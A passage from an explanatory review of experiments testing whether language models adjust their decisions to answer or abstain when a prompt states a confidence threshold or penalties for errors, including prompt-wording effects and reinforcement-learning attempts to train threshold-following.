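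In the harshest of the main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 89% confident. On GPQA, the models averaged −3.66 points per question when they weren't told this rule and −3.47 when they were. Declining every question would have scored zero. GPT-4o's results without the rule imply that it got about half of the questions right, so it should have declined most of them, but telling it the rule raised its score only from −3.34 to −3.21.

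Wu and colleagues also tested a scoring rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could only lower the score, but the models declined just 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. They also made the opposite mistake, declining some questions when a wrong answer lost nothing.

To test whether the models were simply bad at weighing gains against losses, the researchers replaced the exam question with a pure gamble for the same points, in which the model could pick one of four boxes or decline to play. Under the rule that made playing pointless, the models now declined in 93% to 99% of the 100 differently worded versions.

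Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could reason about expected values but failed to combine this with answering a question and estimating their own chances of being right. Another explanation is that training had given the models a strong habit of answering exam questions, which a gamble about boxes didn't trigger. The results fit both explanations. Either way, a model's ability to explain a scoring rule correctly gives an operator little evidence that it will apply the rule to its own answers.

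Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models in 2026, with a framework called RiskEval. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for an error that ranged from 0.1 to 100. These penalties imply thresholds from 9% to 99%, but the prompt did not include a threshold.

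Abstention barely changed across the whole range. Wang and colleagues report that the models kept answering almost every question even when abstaining was clearly better. The base prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. But a second version that also told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident enough made hardly any difference.

An abstention rate that barely changes as the penalty rises isn't always a mistake. Most of the models nearly always solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so they have little reason to abstain until the penalty is very high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a well-calibrated model would decline most questions at almost any penalty, so its abstention rate would also be fairly flat, but much higher. GPQA is a more informative test because most of the models know many of the answers but not all of them.

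On GPQA at penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.95, with a calibration error of 0.07, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched that confidence just 42% of the time. The mismatch was larger for GPT-5-nano, whose decisions matched its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time. It answered despite an average stated confidence of 0.68, when even a penalty of 10 requires 0.91 to justify answering.

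On Humanity's Last Exam, the problem for some models was instead that they overstated their confidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated an average confidence of 0.94, so its own estimates justified many of its answers even when the penalty for errors was high. Most of the small models that Moon tested also overstated their confidence.

### Whether the models have confidence they could use

A model's stated confidence may not reflect the internal signal that leads it to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues looked for that signal in Gemma 3 27B by comparing its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) on 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence. The average difference between the two sets gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model worked on 500 other questions.

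Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push toward low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, and about 28% with no push. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal helps cause abstention. However, the researchers had chosen the examples by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with the probability it gave to the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than doubt about the answer. The result also doesn't show that the model can compare its confidence with a threshold, because the prompt in this phase didn't contain one.

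A confidence signal can control abstention without being accurate. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

GPT-4o made a similarly poor trade when the prompt allowed it to abstain and urged caution without stating a threshold. When it had to choose an answer to each of the 1,000 questions, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. It gave up 337 correct answers to avoid 229 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error loses about 1.5 points or more.

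Researchers have had more success by taking part of the decision away from the model. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the software returned the first response; otherwise it returned "I don't know". With the rule stated at L = 1, this check raised Gemini 3 Pro's net score from 46 to 55 and GPT-5's from 18 to 30. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 4 and 3 points. The check also improved every model's score at the stricter thresholds. Disagreement between a model's responses is a sign that it may be wrong, and the models apparently did not make full use of that sign when they decided on their own.

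Wu and colleagues instead split the task into three prompts, a method called prompt chaining. The model answered the question, then estimated the probability that its answer was correct, then used that estimate and the scoring rule to decide whether to submit the answer. The last step closely resembles the gamble that the models handled well.

| Average of six models, correct +1, wrong −8 | No rule stated | Rule stated | Prompt chaining |
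|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently help, so separating them seems to matter. The models explicitly calculated expected values much more often when the decision had its own prompt. Without such a calculation, a model can make an obvious mistake. In one sample response, a model that was 95% confident declined to answer because the possible loss seemed too large, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

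Even with chaining, all six models scored below zero on GPQA at both harsh settings. GPT-4o scored −0.05 with chaining when an error lost 8 points, but −1.12 when an error lost only 4. This could be because its stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 89%, high enough to pass the threshold at a penalty of 4 but not at a penalty of 8. If so, the model was applying the rule correctly to inflated confidence figures, and it did better at the higher penalty mainly because it stopped answering.

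Chaining also hurt performance when the penalty for errors was small. With 8 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options gains points on average, but the models still declined some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to abstain in such cases. An operator who knows that guesses are harmless can easily remove the option, but a user who switches between casual and serious questions would need some other way to control abstention.

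After each model responded, Wang and colleagues used software to compare its stated confidence with L/(1 + L), and counted the answer only if the confidence was high enough. The table shows results for five of their ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + L, which makes different penalties comparable, and an abstention scores zero.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Humanity's Last Exam: software decides | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: software decides |
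|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

All ten models improved by a large amount on both sets of questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam all ten still scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher than using the software. On GPQA only three scored above zero, by at most 0.007. Nearly all the gain at these penalties therefore came from answering less. The comparison shows that the models answered far too often, but it offers little evidence that their stated confidence can be used to identify answers likely enough to be correct to be worth giving at such high penalties.

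The method can even slightly hurt an underconfident model. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 0.81 but was right considerably more often. Making it abstain based on its stated confidence led it to withhold correct answers, and its score fell slightly.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison settles why some models responded and others didn't.

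| Test | What the prompt stated | Questions | Room to reason | Effect of a stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Short factual questions | Yes | More abstention in all cases but one, still too many errors |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Threshold | The same kind, with four options | Almost none | More abstention, at the wrong point and too gradually |
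| Wu and colleagues | Points for each outcome | Exam questions with four options | Yes | Slightly better scores at high penalties |
| Wang and colleagues | Points for each outcome | Mathematics, science and expert questions | Yes | Almost none |

These results suggest that models respond better to a stated threshold than to points. In two of the tests, GPT-4o answered far too many science questions when given the points and declined far too many factual questions when given a threshold. DeepSeek models from the V3 family responded to thresholds in one test but hardly at all to penalties in another. Converting a penalty into a threshold is simple arithmetic, but the model has to do it unprompted. An operator can do the conversion in advance and write "90%" rather than "an error loses nine points".

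The evidence for this advice is only indirect. Kalai and colleagues compared penalty and reward wordings in a small test and found similar performance. But the article's example of a penalty wording also states the threshold, so the comparison may not have tested whether models can convert a penalty into a threshold. The tests in the table also used different questions and described the abstention option differently, and that wording can matter a great deal.

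The range of penalties matters too. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offered 4 points for a correct answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Going from the smallest penalty to the largest only raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so a model that is 60% sure of its answers should answer at all three penalties. (Abstaining was always best because the researchers had removed the correct option, but the prompt didn't reveal this.) By contrast, RiskEval's penalties cover almost the entire range of thresholds, so its flat results are much harder to explain away.

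How much more often a model should abstain under a stricter threshold depends on how hard the questions are. It should abstain more only if its chance of answering some questions correctly falls between the old threshold and the new one. An operator testing a setting should therefore use questions of mixed difficulty from its own customers.

More reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make models respond to penalties. GPT-4o had almost no room to reason in the test where it responded to thresholds, while two models that reason at length were among those that didn't respond to penalties in RiskEval. Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, thinking lowered its average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.76, closer to its actual accuracy, and reduced its losses. But its decisions matched its stated confidence less often,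 12% of the time instead of 18%. Wu and colleagues had found a similar gap between confidence and decisions in two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, o3-mini scored −1.74 when the prompt stated the rule, and only chaining brought it up to −0.52. Chaining raised DeepSeek-R1's score from −1.41 to −0.23.

The age of the models explains some of the weak results from 2025, but not why the two experiments on newer models disagree, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same generation, as do Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Size may matter more, because Kalai and colleagues mostly tested each company's larger models, while RiskEval included many small ones. Yet GPT-5-mini mostly complied when told never to abstain, so even a small model can respond strongly to a simple instruction.

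Moon's November 2026 experiments are the most recent of these tests, but they cover open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters rather than the strongest models. On a verified subset of SimpleQA, Moon tested four of the smaller models at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. All four scored below zero at both thresholds, as the four larger models had, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9.

None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026. These models can answer more questions correctly, so they should make fewer errors even if the threshold has no effect on them. Fable 5.2's high net score on AA-Omniscience is consistent with this, but that test uses a single penalty, so it can't show how the model would respond to a higher one.

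## Is it the threshold or the wording that models respond to?

A prompt that states a threshold usually also mentions abstaining, which can itself make a model more cautious. Suppose the kitchen shop tells its assistant to say "I don't know" unless it is 75% sure, and the assistant declines 60 of the original 100 questions, exactly as many as it should. From this count, the shop can't tell whether the assistant compared its chances with 75% or just became more cautious because the instruction mentioned "I don't know". If the shop then lowers the figure to 50%, an assistant that follows the threshold would answer 30 more questions, while one that reacted to the words would answer about as many as before.

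### What following a threshold requires

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold. For this to be useful, the model must first treat abstaining as an available reply. It must also compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, rather than take "75%" as a general call for care. Finally, it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. Telling the model that "I don't know" is a permitted reply helps only with the first requirement, but it can raise the abstention rate even when the others aren't met.

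Nobody can directly observe p, a model's probability of being correct, so Moon relies on the two checks mentioned earlier. A compliant model will pass both as long as p doesn't depend on the stated threshold. If the model declines a question at threshold t₁, then p is at most t₁ and therefore below any higher threshold t₂, so the model must also decline at t₂. Every question it answers at t₂ must therefore be among those it answers at t₁, and coverage cannot rise with the threshold.

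Checking individual questions can reveal failures that don't show up in coverage. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 70 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 40 at 0.9. Coverage is correct at both thresholds, but ten of those 40 are questions the assistant declined at 0.5. An assistant that followed the threshold, and whose confidence in each answer stayed the same, would not answer a question at 0.9 after declining it at 0.5.

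A model that makes the same decisions at every threshold would pass both checks, so a tester also has to see whether coverage falls when it should. A reversal doesn't always mean that the model ignored the threshold, because its decisions might be partly random.

### One added line compared with a higher threshold

The 12 small models in Moon's main test were versions of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 from three stages of training. For the wording comparisons, the models answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. Moon stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' bracketed note. In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

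| Share of questions declined | "I abstain" line | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of the 12 versions | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
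| OLMo 2 32B | No | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. The models declined 4% of the questions without the note and 24% when it stated a threshold of 0.5, so including the note had some effect, but the number in it hardly mattered.

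A model that followed the threshold would have changed its behavior a good deal. When Moon rescaled each model's P(True) to match its accuracy, the rescaled value was above 0.5 for 46% of these questions on average and above 0.9 for only 4%.

With the line added, the 12 versions already declined 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, so they could not abstain much more often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because four other models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, declined between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

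The flat rates would also comply with the threshold if the models rated almost all their answers as probably wrong. For the released version of OLMo 3, that rating would have been roughly justified, because it declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got only 32% of those questions right when it had to answer them. But the model stated a confidence of 90% or higher for 93% of its answers, which doesn't fit this explanation.

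Without the line, many decisions failed the question-by-question check. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the models answered some questions at a higher threshold that they had declined at a lower one. This happened on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40.1% for the released OLMo 3. The OLMo 2 versions had the lowest shares, at 1.4% to 2.5%, but they declined so few questions that few reversals were possible.

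Moon limited randomness by having the models always pick the most probable next word. In a smaller test, Moon let the four released models choose words at random according to their probabilities, and asked each of 100 questions five times. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions. If an assistant behaved this way, a customer might get an answer on one attempt and an abstention on the next with the same threshold.

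Moon also tried other wordings. All but one of them imply a threshold of 75%.

| Wording | Average share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| The bracketed note, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The bracketed note alone | 20% |
| A mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Below 75%, reply "I don't know", which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
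| Say "I don't know" if you don't know the answer (no threshold) | 55% |
| The bracketed note, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, so it isn't certain which matters. But asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it without restricting the format, so naming the reply seems to be the main cause. Many operators ask for short replies for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the shop could halve its assistant's abstentions by doing so without noticing.

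### When the researcher supplies the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it can't accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model a question, the model's earlier answer, and a stated probability, from 20% to 95%, that the answer was correct. The prompt then gave the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

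Moon estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to give the answer or abstain. For a compliant model, this equals the threshold.

| Switching point | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant model | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| OLMo 3 | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 | 11% | 7% | 5% |

The switching points of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 rose with the threshold, but not by enough. Tulu 3's switching point fell as the threshold rose, and it lay below 20%, the lowest probability tested, so its exact values are extrapolations. OLMo 2 hardly reacted to the supplied probability, so its switching points have no clear meaning.

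The changes were also gradual. Moon summarized them by comparing thresholds of 50% and 90%. When the supplied probability is between 60% and 85%, a compliant model answers at the lower threshold and withholds the answer at the higher one. At 20%, 40% or 95%, it makes the same decision at both. The measure is the average drop in the probability of answering in the cases where the decision should change, minus the average drop in the cases where it shouldn't. A model scores 1 if it complies perfectly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The measure penalizes gradual responses heavily, so a model with the right switching points but a fairly smooth transition might score only about 0.2. The 12 versions averaged 0.037, which is low even allowing for that penalty.

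Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 may not have treated the probability Moon gave them as correct. Their decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) for the answer as on that probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability and still responded weakly to the threshold, so its result is better evidence that the model failed to apply the threshold.

When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues had found a similar effect when they replaced exam questions with a gamble about boxes. These models can partly make the comparison in the abstract, but an actual question seems to interfere with it.

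Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But their abstention rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points when they had to judge their own answers. Evidently, a model can compare a given probability with a threshold without making the same comparison with its own estimate.

### Which questions the models decline, and how graders count them

A model that abstains at the right rate may still decline the wrong questions. Moon therefore compared the questions each version declined with an equal number on which the model's P(True) was lowest. On average, the models gave up about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by declining the questions with the lowest P(True). But the difference varied widely between versions, from 19 more to 29 fewer.

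The result also depended on the grader. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged whether a reply attempted an answer. At a threshold of 0.75, it counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions not declared there. Nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared, so a simpler grader that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost none in those models. On the four versions where Moon could make the comparison with both graders, the excess of lost correct answers was about 10 per 100 abstentions with the main grader and 30 with the simpler one.

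The language-model grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the phrase-based grader, which suggests that it judges content better. But if the shop's software passes a question to staff only when the reply contains "I don't know", it will miss undeclared abstentions, and the phrase-based count will be closer to the number of questions that reach staff. The "I abstain" line nearly removes this problem, since the two graders then disagreed on at most 1% of replies.

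The finding that a higher threshold didn't raise abstention holds with either grader. How far it extends to other models is less clear. None of Moon's models was among the strongest, all the questions were short and factual, and in three model families the larger version responded more when Moon supplied the probability. Kalai and colleagues' four larger models abstained more at higher thresholds in nearly every case. Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, only the numbers in their note changed, so other wording can't explain the rise in abstention over that range. The change from 0 to 0.5 is harder to interpret because the wording also changes, from "never abstain" to permission to abstain.

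A good score is weak evidence that a model is following the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question, well above the zero it would have earned by never answering. But it declined questions about as often at a threshold of 0.5 (40%) as at 0.9 (37%), so its usual rate of declining just happened to suit a threshold of 0.75.

### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

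*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all 14,267 PopQA questions to test how much the announced points matter and whether a model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong. The model first answers or says "I don't know". Whenever it abstains, it must then give its best guess, which shows whether abstaining prevented a wrong answer or withheld a correct one.

Zong and colleagues add the share of potential errors that the model withheld to the share of potential correct answers that it gave, then subtract 1. The score is 1 if the model withholds every error and no correct answer, and it averages 0 if the model abstains at random. The shop's assistant would get 32 of its original 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. At a threshold of 0.5, it withholds 21 of those 32 errors and gives 59 of its 68 correct answers, so it scores 21/32 + 59/68 − 1, or about 0.52. An assistant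 that declined 30 questions at random would have the same coverage but score 0 on average.

An ordinary instruction to say "I don't know" when the model truly doesn't know had very different effects on three models. Without the instruction, each model answered at least 96% of more than 14,000 questions. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70.4%, GPT-5 mini answered 29.0%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, or roughly 30 questions. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have gotten wrong, but also 53% of those it would have gotten right. An operator who moved this instruction from one model to another could turn a useful assistant into one that almost never answers.

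In the experiments with points, models also had to give a confidence figure. In the main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point. If a wrong answer loses β points and an abstention earns γ, answering is worthwhile when p − β(1 − p) > γ, which gives a threshold of (γ + β)/(1 + β). The table applies this formula to the settings that Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold, errors lose 0 | Coverage, errors lose 0 | Threshold, errors lose 1 | Coverage, errors lose 1 |
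|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 0% | 88% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 77% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 65% |

Telling the models that abstaining earned 0.2 points lowered coverage by 11 percentage points when wrong answers had no penalty and by 16 when they had a one-point penalty. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 moved the implied threshold much further than introducing the reward had, but lowered coverage by only 3 or 4 more percentage points. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 61% at both rewards when wrong answers had no penalty. The models responded mainly to whether abstaining earned anything, and Moon draws the same conclusion from these results.

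Coverage was sometimes lower at a lower threshold, although a compliant model would have answered at least as many questions. GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the questions when the points implied a threshold of 50% and the prompt mentioned no reward for abstaining, but 77% when the points implied a threshold of 20% and the prompt did mention one.

The penalty mattered little, even at extreme values. With a reward of 0.4 points for abstaining, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points lifts the implied threshold from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its potential errors before the change and 47% after it. Raising the reward to 40 points had a larger effect, increasing the share withheld to 78%. But abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a correct answer, so no question was worth attempting, and the model still gave 68% of its potential correct answers.

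Zong and colleagues' full method adds five general principles to the system message, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. None of these principles includes a threshold, but adding them lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 69% to 56% when the reward was 0.4 and the penalty was 1. This is a larger change than any produced by raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8.

These principles helped models abstain on the right questions, not just become more cautious. GPT-5 mini's score for this rose from 0.38 to 0.44, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 0.22 to 0.38, and Llama 3 8B's from 0.24 to 0.49. Asking for a confidence figure also helped. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full method, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% and its score fell to 0.30. Good wording can therefore help a model abstain on the right questions even if the model doesn't follow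 a threshold.

The improvement was still too small for the stated points. With the full method, 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were correct, so an average answer earned 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points. Saying "I don't know" earned 0.4. The model averaged 0.34 points per question overall and would have done better by never answering. (Zong and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and it might have done better with more.)

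### Extra options and reasons to abstain

The answer options can matter as much as the instruction. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems with the options "True" and "False", then added "Unknown". Every problem had a true or false answer. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on exam questions with four options.

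Models abstained nearly as often when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One response explicitly used "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the abstentions didn't reflect a lack of ability.

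This result is less damning than it sounds. A guess between two options is right half the time, so 66% suggests considerable doubt, and a user who wanted 75% certainty should have welcomed many of these abstentions. "Unknown" can also be a substantive answer to a logic problem, meaning that the premises don't settle the question. The models seem to have used it that way, since they attributed at least 94.6% of the abstentions to the problem and not to their own inability. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. Still, the experiment shows that adding an option can change a model's behavior even when the stakes stay the same. In the Gemma 4 family, this effect was weaker in the larger instruction-trained models.

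Telling a model why it might need to abstain can also affect its behavior more than the penalty does. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* compared three instructions on mathematics questions from which the correct option had been removed. The first gave only the scoring rule, the second also mentioned uncertainty, and the third explicitly told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The paper counted how often a model still picked an option on questions it had consistently solved in their original form.

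| Picked a wrong option | Lose 0.5, told options may all be wrong | Lose 2, told options may all be wrong | Lose 1, scoring rule only | Lose 1, told to consider uncertainty | Lose 1, told options may all be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28% | 27% | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47% | 46% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 10% | 31% | 33% | 9% |

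Across all six models in this comparison, changing the penalty shifted the result by at most 1.5 points, while the explicit warning lowered it by 8 to 30 points compared with the scoring rule alone. The penalties covered a narrow range of thresholds, so the models had little reason to change their decisions. The warning gave them useful information about what could be wrong with the question. Both results are compatible with sensible behavior. Even with the warning, though, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had solved before, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%.

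Models that interpret images sometimes react to the stated reason for abstaining too. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on pictures with poor visibility. In dense fog, one model chose "I don't know" on 53% of the questions, but it abstained on 85% when the option said the image was too unclear to decide. Two others reacted almost identically to both wordings. Another chose the option saying the image was too unclear on 96% of the questions about clear images.

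In a separate test on image questions, *Dr. No* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain improved a combined score for answering and refusing. The gain seemed to come from more caution in general, not from better choices about which questions to refuse.

Kumaran and colleagues had to search for a wording that would make Gemma 3 27B respond to the threshold. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions at most thresholds and only 34.4% at the strictest ones. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these produced more than 80% abstention, and the researchers chose the one that produced the most. With that wording, the threshold affected how often Gemma abstained, although Gemma still switched to abstaining at too low a threshold.

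### Testing a threshold before relying on it

Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and how the questions it answers differ from those another method answers at the same coverage. Evaluators should also explain how they count abstentions. An evaluation that changes the threshold should keep every other word of the prompt the same. It should also include a version of the prompt that permits abstention without giving a number, to show how much of the effect comes from permission alone.

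An operator who writes a threshold into a system prompt can run a small version of this test. The shop could ask its 100 questions with the threshold at 50% and again at 90%, using the full system prompt it will deploy to customers. If the assistant followed the threshold and judged its chances well, it would answer 70 questions the first time and 40 of those 70 the second time. If it answers about 55 both times, the number is having no effect, though the wording around it may be.

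The shop could still keep such a prompt if the resulting coverage and accuracy suit it. It should then choose between whole wordings by their measured results and not expect to adjust caution by editing the number. Specifying the exact words of an abstention makes it easier for software to detect, but the shop has to check that this hasn't sharply reduced coverage. It has to repeat the test when it changes the model or adds an unrelated instruction, such as a request for short replies.

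Letting customers choose the threshold requires stronger evidence. If the shop's website had a slider that inserted any threshold from 50% to 90% into the prompt, a model like those Moon tested would give nearly the same answers at every setting. A customer who chose 90% before asking about an oven fuse would get no extra protection, and might trust the answer more because of the setting.

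## Training a model to obey a threshold it is given

The researchers discussed so far changed only the prompt. A developer can also train a model on many thresholds, with rewards that depend on the threshold given. Developers have had more success training a separate model for each penalty than training one model that adjusts, although in theory training on many thresholds should produce a model that follows any threshold.

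### How a threshold becomes part of training

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model after each batch to make high-scoring responses more likely. To include a threshold, the developer draws a random value of t, say 0.75, for each training question and writes it in the prompt. The model answers or says "I don't know". The program scores the response on the penalty scale described earlier, so a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 when t is 0.75.

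With this penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability of being correct is above t, so the threshold rule is the policy with the highest expected reward. This is true at every threshold, so the rule also maximizes the average reward across thresholds, whatever distribution the developer draws them from.

Training may still not find this policy. Until a model learns to use the number in the prompt, it in effect faces a single average penalty. Suppose the kitchen shop trains its assistant with penalties of 0, 1 and 9 in equal shares. The average is 3.3, which implies a threshold of 0.77, so an assistant that ignores the number does best by answering only the 40 easiest questions every time. As calculated earlier, this scores about 31 on average, while adjusting to each penalty would score about 45. Training therefore rewards using the number,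 but to gain those 14 points the assistant has to combine it with its confidence in each answer, which is much harder to learn than becoming more cautious in general.

Drawing t evenly between 0 and 1 adds another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. It is 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and 999 points at 0.999. If the developer caps t at 0.99, the average penalty is about 3.7, and with a cap of 0.999 it is about 5.9. A model that ignores t would learn to be very cautious from such training, even for users who set the threshold to zero. (Some algorithms rescale the rewards, which softens this effect.)

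### Single models that barely adjust

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems, drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, and used the wording from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They tested it every ten training steps, up to step 60, on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

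The trained model's rates of abstention and error didn't change with the threshold. It declined too many problems even at a threshold of zero, and often solved fewer than the same model trained with an ordinary reward for correct answers. It made fewer errors as training went on, so it had learned to be more cautious, but regardless of the threshold.

Moon correctly cites this experiment as evidence that reinforcement learning left decisions insensitive to t. The result is easy to miss because Wu, Liu and colleagues also report models that adapt well to any threshold. Those models produce a confidence figure, which software then compares with the threshold. The threshold was included in the prompt only in a preliminary run on one small model. That run shows that the simplest form of the method can easily fail, but not that longer or better training would fail too.

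In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran a more informative test, because they compared an adjustable model with models trained for one penalty each. Their method, "reinforced hesitation", uses the same scoring but sets the penalty L directly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For the adjustable model, they drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for each problem and stated it in the prompt. They also trained five separate models, one for each penalty.

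On 2,538 other problems, the adjustable model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the five separate models.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a model with only one penalty, 3.6, the average of the five. It still slightly outperformed the adjustable model, which is good evidence that the adjustable model had learned something close to the average policy. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training, and cite research showing that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first.

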